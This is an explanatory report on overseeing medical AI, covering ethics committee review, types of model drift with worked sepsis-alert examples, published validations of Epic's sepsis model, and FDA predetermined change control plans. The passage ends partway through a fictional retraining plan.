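# Overseeing medical AI that changes over time: model drift, cross-border data transfer and ethics review

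## How medical AI is studied, approved and put to use

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that derives its rules from data, instead of following rules written by a programmer, and helps people detect, predict or treat disease. Some systems mark suspicious areas on a mammogram. Others estimate which patients on a ward are about to get worse, or draft the doctor's note after a consultation. WAM's *74% of EU countries use AI tools in health services* (2026) cites figures from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Union showing that about three quarters of EU countries use AI in imaging, disease detection or clinical decisions, and 63% offer patients a chatbot. The figures count countries, not hospitals, so they give little idea of how many patients these tools reach.

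Two older institutions check these systems. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, is the independent body that must approve research with people before it starts. A device regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the public authority, or a body acting under its rules, that decides whether a medical device may be sold. Both developed to review things that stay the same, such as a study that follows a written plan or an implant sold in the form in which it was tested. But medical AI changes after approval, because the patients and the care around it change and because its makers release new versions. WHO addressed the ethics side of this problem in *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, a report launched on 21 September 2026.

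### A fictional sepsis alert

Suppose a company in country A builds software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a delay of hours can matter. A hospital in country B buys the software. The hospital admits 500 patients a month.

The core of the software is a model, a mathematical function that takes temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory values and returns an estimated probability of sepsis. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how much each measurement counts. A simple statistical model has a few dozen parameters, while a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's estimates on old records match what happened to those patients as closely as possible.

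A probability alone does not call a nurse to the bed. For that somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. The mathematics does not settle where it should lie, since a low threshold produces more false alarms and a high one more missed cases. At the threshold that the company chose, the results for 1,000 patients, or two months of admissions, look like this:

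| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger the alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not trigger it, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Doctors and nurses on the ward do not know either figure from experience, because they do not know in advance who has sepsis. They experience the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which is 80 of 170, or 47%.

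People often expect a specificity of 90% to mean that nine alerts in ten are right. The reason it does not is that patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by nine to one, so that a small error rate among them still yields many false alarms. Written out, with prevalence for the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

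With the hospital's numbers, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 0.47. Prevalence varies between hospitals, so the same model's alerts can be much more trustworthy at one hospital than at another.

The threshold matters as much, and the hospital can change it without changing any of the model's parameters. If lowering it raised sensitivity to 90% and reduced specificity to 80%, the alert would catch ten more cases per 1,000 patients. It would also produce 180 false alarms instead of 90, and only a third of all alerts would be correct.

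### From training data to the bedside

The company begins with old patient records. Whether an ethics committee reviews this work depends on the country. WHO notes that in the United States, federal rules on research with human participants do not cover research on health records without identifying details. A company there can therefore train a complete model before any ethics committee knows about it. The Indian Council of Medical Research, by contrast, requires ethics review for the use of health data sets.

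Developers then test the model on records that were not used in training. Internal validation uses records held back from the developers' own data; external validation uses an independent data set, ideally from hospitals with different patients and practices. Developers often do no further testing, and few publish their findings. WHO cites a count of only 65 randomised trials of AI interventions in medical settings published between 2020 and 2022. The count is some years old, but hospitals were already using such tools widely during that period.

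A project needs an ethics committee once its software runs on current hospital patients. Researchers often start with a silent phase, in which the model produces scores but nobody treating the patients acts on them. WHO describes such a plan for a tool meant to identify bacteria and fungi in microscope images. The team had 25,000 images and proposed to validate its algorithms in clinics without basing any decisions on them. The committee asked how the team would stop clinicians from using the results in their decisions anyway. In a later study, staff can see the output and researchers can measure whether patients do better. Good predictions do not guarantee better outcomes; in one randomised trial WHO mentions, an algorithm predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, yet mortality and length of stay remained the same.

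The device regulator assesses the product rather than the study. The manufacturer declares the software's intended purpose, including which patients it is for and who will use it, and the regulator judges whether the evidence shows adequate safety and performance for that purpose. Higher-risk devices need more evidence. In the United States, the FDA decides, and many manufacturers gain permission to sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no clinical trial. In the European Union, organisations known as notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk devices under the supervision of national authorities. People call all of these routes "approval", although the FDA reserves the word for its strictest one. Permission to sell a device in one country does not by itself allow its sale in another, where the regulator may rely on the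 earlier decision or require its own assessment.

The hospital then makes choices that no regulator made for it. Its staff connect the alert to the local record system, match the company's names for blood tests to their own, decide whose phone the alert goes to, and sometimes change its threshold. Often nobody outside the hospital reviews these choices. After the launch, the manufacturer must handle complaints, report serious incidents to the regulator and correct faults, but the hospital sees the patients, and each has information that the other needs.

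According to WHO, a large vendor of electronic health records developed a sepsis prediction model on its own patient records and quickly released it to many US health systems. Independent researchers later found, in results the company contests, that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, although it sent alerts for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. This led to alert fatigue, in which staff who receive too many useless warnings stop responding to them. The company eventually released a new version with different input variables, a different definition of when sepsis begins, and advice to hospitals on tuning it to local needs. The fictional alert fires about as often, for 17% of patients, but its figures are somewhat generous because it catches 80 in 100 cases, while the real one caught about 33.

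### Locked models, learning models and language models

The fictional alert is a locked model. Until the company releases a new version, its parameters stay fixed and the same measurements produce the same score. In a continuously learning model, the parameters change during use as new data arrive. A learning version of the alert would adapt to its hospital's patients, which could make it more accurate there, but after a year it would differ from the copy in another hospital and from the copy the regulator assessed. Regulators have so far approved mostly locked models.

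In a "locked" model, only the parameters are fixed. Its performance can still change when its patients, its data or the care around it change, which is known as model drift. The manufacturer can also make an update, which is a deliberate change to the model, its threshold, its instructions or its software.

General-purpose language models fit this scheme less well. Their developers train them on vast amounts of text, first to continue a passage plausibly and then to follow instructions, without a particular medical task in mind. WHO prefers the wider term "large multimodal models", since many also handle images and sound, and sees uses for them in diagnosis and care, tools for patients, clerical work, teaching, and research and drug development. Some of these uses spread quickly. The record vendor behind the sepsis alert also introduced another company's tool for drafting clinical notes,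 which produced more than 150,000 notes in twelve months. In early 2024, the vendor had 60 clinical uses of AI in development.

Sensitivity and specificity require a fixed question with a yes-or-no answer, so they do not suit free-text output. The output also depends on how the user words the request. WHO points out that this makes research on models that generate text hard to interpret, because a result may come from the model or only from the phrasing. In a hospital product, the supplier usually adds standing instructions that the user never sees, so changing one sentence of them can alter the system without changing any of the model's parameters.

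A language model's intended purpose determines whether medical device law covers it. In most countries, a company that sells one to suggest diagnoses is selling a medical device. The same model often falls outside device law when it drafts letters, and the technology company that trained it may never have claimed any medical purpose.

### What an ethics committee approves

An ethics committee reviews a protocol, the document in which researchers set out their question, whom they will include, what will happen to those people and their data, how they will analyse the results, and how they will obtain consent. The committee can approve the protocol, ask for changes or reject it. Researchers must have approval before they start the study.

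Two international texts supply the common standards. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, first adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024, sets out principles for medical research with human participants. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), gives more detailed instructions. Neither text is a law, but most countries have put such standards into their laws or regulations. WHO considers both incomplete for AI because the revised Declaration does not yet fully account for research through digital tools and the CIOMS guidelines do not specifically address AI.

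A study can change after an ethics committee approves it. Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers must report departures from the protocol to the committee, which decides whether they are legitimate. A lasting departure can become an amendment, a formal change to the protocol. Committees must also have the authority to monitor a study while it runs. They examine it repeatedly, a process called continuing review, and researchers must supply information for this, especially about serious adverse events, and submit a final report. A committee that finds misconduct may halt the study but can seldom punish anyone.

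Under these rules, the sepsis alert gets a good deal of supervision, but only during the trial. Because the sponsor is in country A and the patients are in country B, the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* call for ethics review in both countries, and the committee in country B must be free to refuse. If the company wants to install a new version of the model halfway through the trial, the researchers have to go back to the committees, because the protocol would no longer describe what patients receive. If the company installs the same version a year after the trial ends, no ethics committee reviews it, because the alert is by then part of ordinary care.

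### Research, quality improvement and ordinary care

Everything in the protocol system therefore depends on whether an activity counts as research. CIOMS reserves the term for activities "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable health knowledge", meaning knowledge intended to hold beyond the place where it was gathered. The ethics committee at WHO's headquarters uses a similar test. It defines research as a systematic collection or analysis of data, intended to generate new knowledge, in which people either undergo an intervention, observation or other interaction, or become identifiable through their records. Quality improvement is work an organisation does to improve its own service or product, and the results only have to hold locally. Ordinary care is what staff do to benefit the individual patient.

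Ordinary care, quality improvement and research differ mainly in purpose. A nurse who takes blood because an alert went off is giving ordinary care. A hospital that compares January's alerts with February's and changes the alert threshold is improving quality. If the hospital randomly chooses which wards get the alert, in order to publish whether it saves lives, it is doing research and needs review by an ethics committee. Patients may be unable to tell the difference, and the quality improvement project could affect more people than the trial. Countries draw the line in different places, and a hospital may begin a project as quality improvement and later decide to publish it.

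There is a practical case for such a line, since a committee that had to approve every local adjustment would have little time for other work. WHO warns that the volume of AI research could overwhelm committees if their mandate grew. But the line also gives companies a lot of discretion. A company may classify work on an algorithm, or a test of how people respond to an experimental chatbot, as product improvement or quality control without ever asking a committee whether it agrees. WHO suggests that the definition of research may have to expand to include the development of commercial tools and even the customisation of a language model for local use. Under that definition, some of what the hospital in country B does when it sets up a new system would need ethics review.

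### What the WHO report covers

WHO wrote its report because member states, ethics committees and AI researchers had asked for one, and addressed it mainly to committees and researchers. It sorts AI-related health research into three categories, all of which the sepsis alert can pass through:

- health-related research with data that uses AI, such as training the model on old records;
- research with AI tools, for instance when the trial team uses a language model to search records for eligible patients or to draft its protocol;
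- research on AI tools, which includes the trial of the alert itself.

An ethics committee is most likely to review the trial, because patients take part in it. National exemptions most often cover training on old records. The report concentrates on research and leaves out AI in drug discovery and development, which WHO covers in a separate publication. It covers device approval only briefly. Only one of its closing suggestions is for regulators, who should analyse the known risks of AI-related research and check that researchers dealt with those an ethics committee had identified.

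WHO's *Virtual launch* (2026), the notice for the September event, advertised "practical recommendations". In the report itself, WHO uses the weaker term "considerations", describes them as only a starting point, and declines to prescribe which AI research should undergo committee review. The considerations are not binding unless a government, funder or institution writes them into its own rules.

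## How a medical AI system drifts without being altered

The fictional sepsis alert's parameters stay fixed between releases, but the patients it scores change. Statisticians describe those patients with a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of inputs x (a patient's measurements) and outcome y (whether that patient develops sepsis). The model drifts when its performance changes because today's patients no longer follow the joint distribution in its training records.

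There are two equivalent ways to write the joint distribution, and they help to pin down what has changed:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) is how common each set of measurements is, and P(y) is how common the outcome is, which for a disease means its prevalence. P(y|x) is the risk of the outcome for a patient with given measurements, the quantity that the model estimates. P(x|y) describes what the measurements of sick or healthy patients look like. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define three changes between an earlier period 1 and a later period 2:

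- Covariate drift: P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x), while P(y|x) stays the same. A hospital starts to admit younger patients, but a given set of measurements carries the same risk as before.
- Label drift, or target drift: P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y), while P(x|y) stays the same. An epidemic makes pneumonia more common, though each case looks the same on an X-ray.
- Concept drift: P₁(y|x) ≠ P₂(y|x). The same measurements now go with a different risk, for instance because of a new treatment or a new rule about who counts as ill.

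Real cases usually mix these types of drift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out examples collected by an expert group hosted by the UK's device regulator. In one, a software update to mammography equipment changed how the images looked, and an unaltered AI system began to recall three times as many women for further tests. The review classes this as covariate drift, but strictly speaking P(y|x) changed too, since a brightness that used to suggest a tumour no longer did.

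Vaccination against COVID-19 caused two kinds of drift at once by making infections both rarer and less deadly. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a mortality model built on unvaccinated patients would dangerously overestimate the risk of death after vaccination. A change in coding rules can cause concept drift even when the patients stay the same. When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the definitions of some diagnoses changed, so the same patient could count as a case under one revision but not the other.

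### The same alert with fewer septic patients

Suppose sepsis falls from 10% to 2% of the hospital's admissions, perhaps because the hospital opens a unit for minor operations, while the alert's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%. Of 1,000 patients, 20 now have sepsis, and the alert catches 16 of them. It also raises 98 false alarms among the other 980. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 47% to 14% (16 of 114).

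The calculation is quicker using odds. An alert multiplies a patient's odds of sepsis by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 before the alert and 8 to 9 after it, a probability of 8/17. At 2%, the odds are 1 to 49 before and 8 to 49 after, a probability of 8/57.

The scores behind the alerts go wrong in the same way. If P(x|y) has not changed, each patient's true odds are now 9/49 of what the model estimates, because that is the ratio of the new starting odds to the old. A patient with a score of 50% has a risk of about 16%, and one with a score of 20% has a risk of about 4%. The model has lost its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. But it still ranks patients as well as before, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number does not change their order.

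The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In this example the AUROC would not change, so a hospital that checked only that measure would conclude that nothing had happened.

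Concept drift can lower sensitivity itself. Suppose surgeons start giving every patient a painkiller that also suppresses fever. Sepsis is as common as it was at the start, 100 cases per 1,000 patients, but 25 of the 80 septic patients who would have triggered an alert now have a normal temperature and stay below the threshold. A normal temperature no longer counts against sepsis as strongly as it did in the training records. If the number of false alarms stays the same, the alert's results per 1,000 patients compare as follows:

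| | At launch | Sepsis falls to 2% | Painkiller hides fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 | 55 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 | 45 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% | 38% |

The nurses would complain most about the fall in prevalence, because almost every alert would waste their time. The painkiller does far more harm, but the only sign of it on the ward is that the alert goes off slightly less often.

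### How much unchanged models drift

Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, used the records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK between 2012 and March 2019, of whom 2.76% died in hospital. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016, then tested the unchanged models and EuroSCORE II, an existing risk score, on the 69,891 operations that followed. Their main measure combines five others covering ranking, calibration, overall accuracy and clinical usefulness.

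The best model averaged 0.728 on this measure. Between the first quarters of 2017 and 2019, its median score fell by 0.029, and the median for a simpler logistic regression fell by 0.021. EuroSCORE II fell least, by 0.014, but performed worst throughout. Every model declined on at least three of the five component measures, but some components showed no clear decline, such as the calibration of the logistic regression.

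These losses are small, and it is hard to tell how lasting they were. Performance dipped sharply three times, each time as the mix of operations or patients shifted. The last dip, from December 2018 to February 2019, overlaps with the final months of the comparison, so part of the measured loss may have been temporary. Dong and colleagues also projected that a neural network, though not the best model, would lose a clinically significant amount of its usefulness by 2030, but they extrapolated from only 27 months of data.

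An unaltered model can keep ranking patients well while its predicted probabilities become less accurate, as happened with data from an emergency department in Perth, Australia. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict at triage which patients would need a bed. They then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, a measure of ranking, averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 of the training years. Its average calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed rates, rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points.

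For a bed manager, calibration matters more than ranking, because the forecast of beds is the sum of all the patients' predicted risks. That forecast was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, compared with almost no error in the training years. Some of the difference is not drift, because a model performs better on the records it was trained on. But the error also varied over time and was largest in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave. Retraining the model every six months reduced the average error to 4.0 beds.

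Other long studies found the same pattern. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which ranking stayed stable for nine years while calibration deteriorated. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026), the AUROC of a model of severe tooth loss built on 2016 survey data fell only slightly by 2024, from 0.864 to 0.850, but by then observed cases were only 79% of the predicted number.

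Some models hardly drifted. A screening score for adolescent suicide attempts, frozen in 2015, kept an AUROC between 0.852 and 0.860 in national surveys up to 2023, according to *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026). Its calibration fluctuated rather than steadily worsening, with observed attempts at 83% of the predicted number in 2017, 102% in 2021 and 90% in 2023.

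*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong records from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on the oldest records still reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the model trained on the most recent, and the model trained on 2013 records performed best. Guan and colleagues also cite four models of hospital mortality in Maryland, tested on 1.83 million discharge records, that remained effective for over a year before gradually declining.

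A locked model does not become outdated after a fixed period. In the Hong Kong comparison, using ten-year-old records reduced performance less than one would expect from many warnings about drift. However, the comparison used AUROC for mortality, which, on the evidence from Perth, is the measure least likely to reveal a problem.

A model's average performance can also hide a decline in one group of patients. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. At one hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered two blood tests lowered the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases by 0.12. The researchers found no shift in the data when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects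 heart damage, although a new test seems the more obvious risk.

Drift is harder to identify in language models. Guan and colleagues cite as an example of drift a study in which GPT-4, asked the same radiology examination questions several months apart, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The company may have changed the model in between, and such models can vary their answers even when nobody has changed anything, so the figure doesn't measure drift alone. A locked language model drifts in a plainer sense when medical guidelines change and its answers still reflect the old ones.

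### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases comes from Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use. The published tests point mostly to poor transfer, although the failure closely resembles drift. Poor transfer means that a model works worse at a new site than where its makers developed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Only about 12% of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved sepsis.

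Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the researchers' use of a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. Epic argued that their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward staff would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic also pointed to a preprint from Colorado, where the model was more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score.

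The objection about the threshold addresses only the criticism about false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced them, but it could not have caught any of the missed patients and might have missed more. It would also have left the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed over what counts as sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition. A model can accurately predict which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis but be much less accurate at predicting who becomes septic.

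None of this shows a decline over time, since Wong and colleagues had no earlier, better result from Michigan to compare with. Later work supports the transfer explanation. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

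The model probably also had a design fault. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that it did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from orders that doctors placed because they already suspected it.

The same model did start alerting more often in the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts around each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% three weeks before to 21% three weeks after. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had 35% fewer patients and the remaining ones were sicker, but the total number of alerts still rose by 43%. After complaints from nurses, the University of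 Michigan paused the alerts. The change in patients is an example of covariate drift, and it had a large effect on staff. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the alerts also became less accurate.

The second version of Epic's model dates from 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But at thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

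Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint on 31,951 hospital stays, reports an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. A per-patient test can use the highest score from the whole stay, whereas a nurse has to decide based on the current score. Neither study shows how the second version's performance changes over time. The four-site test covers only the period straight after installation, and in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

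### When a model changes the outcomes used to judge it

Unlike in the cases so far, a model can affect the outcomes it predicts. A sepsis alert is meant to prompt someone to act, and that action can change whether the patient becomes septic.

Suppose the fictional alert works well, and early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 40 of the 80 patients it correctly flags. The records now contain 60 sepsis cases, 40 with an alert and 20 without. Anyone who evaluates the alert from those records will count the 40 patients whose sepsis was prevented as false alarms. They will find a sensitivity of 67% instead of 80%, and will count only 40 of 170 alerts as correct, or 24% instead of 47%.

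Retraining on these records makes the problem worse because they link dangerous measurements to good outcomes, so the new version gives such patients lower risk scores. Staff then receive fewer alerts and treat fewer patients early, and some of the cases that early treatment had been preventing occur again. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this process with data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in two US health systems. A mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, depending on how often clinicians followed it and how well their treatment worked. Hospitals rarely know either of those things, so the simulation shows that the effect can be large but not how large it is in practice.

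The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis in records by organ failure together with a suspected infection, and they infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, a false alarm can be recorded as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured for Epic's second version. They note that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch and that the old version had already been sending alerts. The new version is therefore unlikely to have distorted the records much further, though the old version may have distorted them already.

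Rotalinti and colleagues note that treatment prompted by a sepsis model can change patients' measurements, doctors' orders and the link between measurements and diagnosis at the same time. There is no established method for working out how much each of these kinds of drift contributes to a decline in the model's performance.

### When clinicians lose skill

The people who use a model can change too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, all without the software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

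Critics suggested that doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they were busier, as the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI. The study was also observational, so the patients examined without AI before and after its introduction may have differed. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may just have paid less attention when the software was off. The result for the patient would be the same, but lapses in attention should be easier to reverse than lost skill.

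Testing the model alone would not detect a decline in nurses' ability to recognise sepsis unaided. If the fictional alert misses 20 of 100 septic patients and nurses recognise 12 of those 20, 8 patients go unnoticed. If the nurses recognise only 6 after some years with the alert, 14 go unnoticed, although the model's sensitivity is still 80%.

### Rating the seriousness of drift

Some drift needs action the same day and some needs none. Rotalinti and colleagues propose to rate it by four features:

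- Speed: whether the change takes days or weeks, or perhaps five to ten years, and whether performance gets worse or better.
- Size: the loss of AUROC, the growth in calibration error, or the number of patients who would receive different care.
- Cause: whether the patients, the way staff practise, the measurements or the labelling of outcomes have changed.
- Impact: the harm to patients, and any consequences for device regulation, data protection, fairness between groups and the hospital's own work.

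The ratings are then compared with two thresholds fixed in advance, one for a warning and a higher one for action. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage tool may justify switching it off during an investigation. Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small drift in a screening tool. The drift caused by the painkiller that hides fever would rate as fast and large, with serious harm to patients, and its cause would be easy to identify once somebody asked the surgeons.

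To find the cause, the review suggests checking performance first, then the patients and the quality of the measurements, then how staff label outcomes. This order works only if a hospital can measure performance, which is difficult when outcomes arrive late or depend on the model.

The scheme is the consensus of an expert group, and the review does not test whether different raters would reach the same verdict. The scheme sets no numerical limits because these depend on the clinical setting. A loss of 0.03 in AUROC might be trivial for a hospital bed forecast but unacceptable for a cancer test, so someone has to decide what loss is acceptable before drift begins.

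## Deliberate updates and which of them need new approval

Once the sepsis alert has drifted, the company can repair it with an update. The device regulator then has to decide whether the repaired alert is still the device it assessed. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) restates the US rule that a manufacturer must make a new submission for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For devices approved through the strictest route, any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a new submission.

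According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA expects a device to stay largely the same in use, but even conventional devices change often. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) counts 53,315 supplementary applications for the 1,678 devices approved through the strictest route by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. It also notes that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices.

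### Six kinds of update

| Update | Example | Is it still the same device? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The company rescales the alert's scores after sepsis becomes rarer | Usually, if the threshold moves with the scores |
| New threshold | The alert goes off at a lower score | Yes, if the regulator assessed that setting |
| Retraining on local data | The company refits the model to one hospital's records | It has the same purpose, but each hospital now has a different model |
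| New input type | The model starts to use nurses' written notes | Doubtful, because nobody has tested it on notes |
| New intended use | The company sells the alert for newborns | No, even if no parameter changes |
| Replacement of an underlying general-purpose model | A technology company replaces the language model on which a diagnostic tool runs | Doubtful, because the purpose stays the same but everything that produces the output changes |

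Recalibration changes only how the model's output translates into a probability, but it can stop most of the alerts if the alert threshold stays the same. When sepsis fell from 10% to 2% of admissions, patients' true odds became 9/49 of what the model estimated, so the company can correct the scores by multiplying the odds by 9/49. A patient who scored exactly 30%, for example, has odds of 3 to 7, which the correction turns into a score of about 7%. If the alert goes off at 30% and the company forgets to move that threshold, only patients whom the old version scored at 70% or more will still trigger an alert. The ward would then miss many patients whom the uncorrected version caught, even though every new score would be accurate.

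It matters who changes a threshold. A hospital that picks a threshold from a range the regulator has assessed is using the device as sold, but a company that changes the default for all its customers alters the performance on which the regulator based its decision.

Retraining may change all of a device's parameters and leave it doing the same job slightly better, so the number of altered parameters is a poor guide to whether it is still the same device. Retraining can also give a device a new ability. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a company retrains software that detects when intensive care patients become unstable. The new version is no better at this, but the company notices that it can also predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because nobody has reviewed the methods for testing a prediction.

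### How the FDA authorises updates in advance

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the reissued guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

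A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can release the listed updates without asking again. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission; the company documents smaller ones in its own records. The guidance does not bind companies, which may propose a different approach that satisfies the law.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company expects to make. The FDA wants these to be limited in number, specific and testable. For each change, the company explains its reasons, how often it expects to make the change, whether a person or the software will carry it out, and whether all customers will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, support for additional scanners, and better performance in a subgroup of the device's intended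 patients.

The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management: where new records come from, how the company establishes each patient's true condition, and how it keeps test records away from the developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the software may change and what triggers the work, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift.
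- Performance evaluation: the measures, the statistical tests and the results that an update must achieve.
- Update procedures: how the new version reaches users, how they learn about it, and how the company will monitor it.

The company has to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version it replaces, because small losses can add up. If each update were allowed to lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity relative to the previous version, five updates could lower the alert's sensitivity from 80% to 70% without failing a test. Similarly, if a company seeks clearance for a rival product because it is equivalent to a device with a plan, the law requires a comparison with the device as it was before the planned updates, unless the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission.

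In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together, because updates that are acceptable separately can be harmful in combination. For example, a recalibration that lowers the scores and a modest rise in the threshold would each reduce the number of alerts, and together they might reduce it too much.

No plan may take a device outside its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is labelled for) too hard to judge in advance. In another of its hypothetical examples, software helps primary care staff assess photographs of skin lesions. The plan allows the company to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It does not cover a heat-sensing camera, which produces a different type of image, or a version for patients to use themselves, which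 has risks that nobody has assessed.

The FDA says it will consider plans for continuously learning models that update automatically, and it suggests that companies limit how far these updates can go. It weighs the risks of each device and doesn't promise any particular outcome.

The labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the supporting data and the device's current performance. It should not mention updates that the company has not yet released, because users might think they already had them. The FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes and their tests that leaves out trade secrets.

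If an update fails its tests, the company must record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a hospital sending laboratory values in the wrong units. A company that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, even if the plan lists the change. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers, and that difference alone requires a new submission. If the company releases such a version without one, its device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can pursue seizure or an injunction.

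### A plan for retraining the sepsis alert

For the fictional alert, a much shortened plan with invented numbers might look like this:

- **Change:** Company staff retrain the model on new records to reduce false alarms, at most once a year. The inputs stay the same, the alert remains for adult inpatients only, and every hospital gets the same version.
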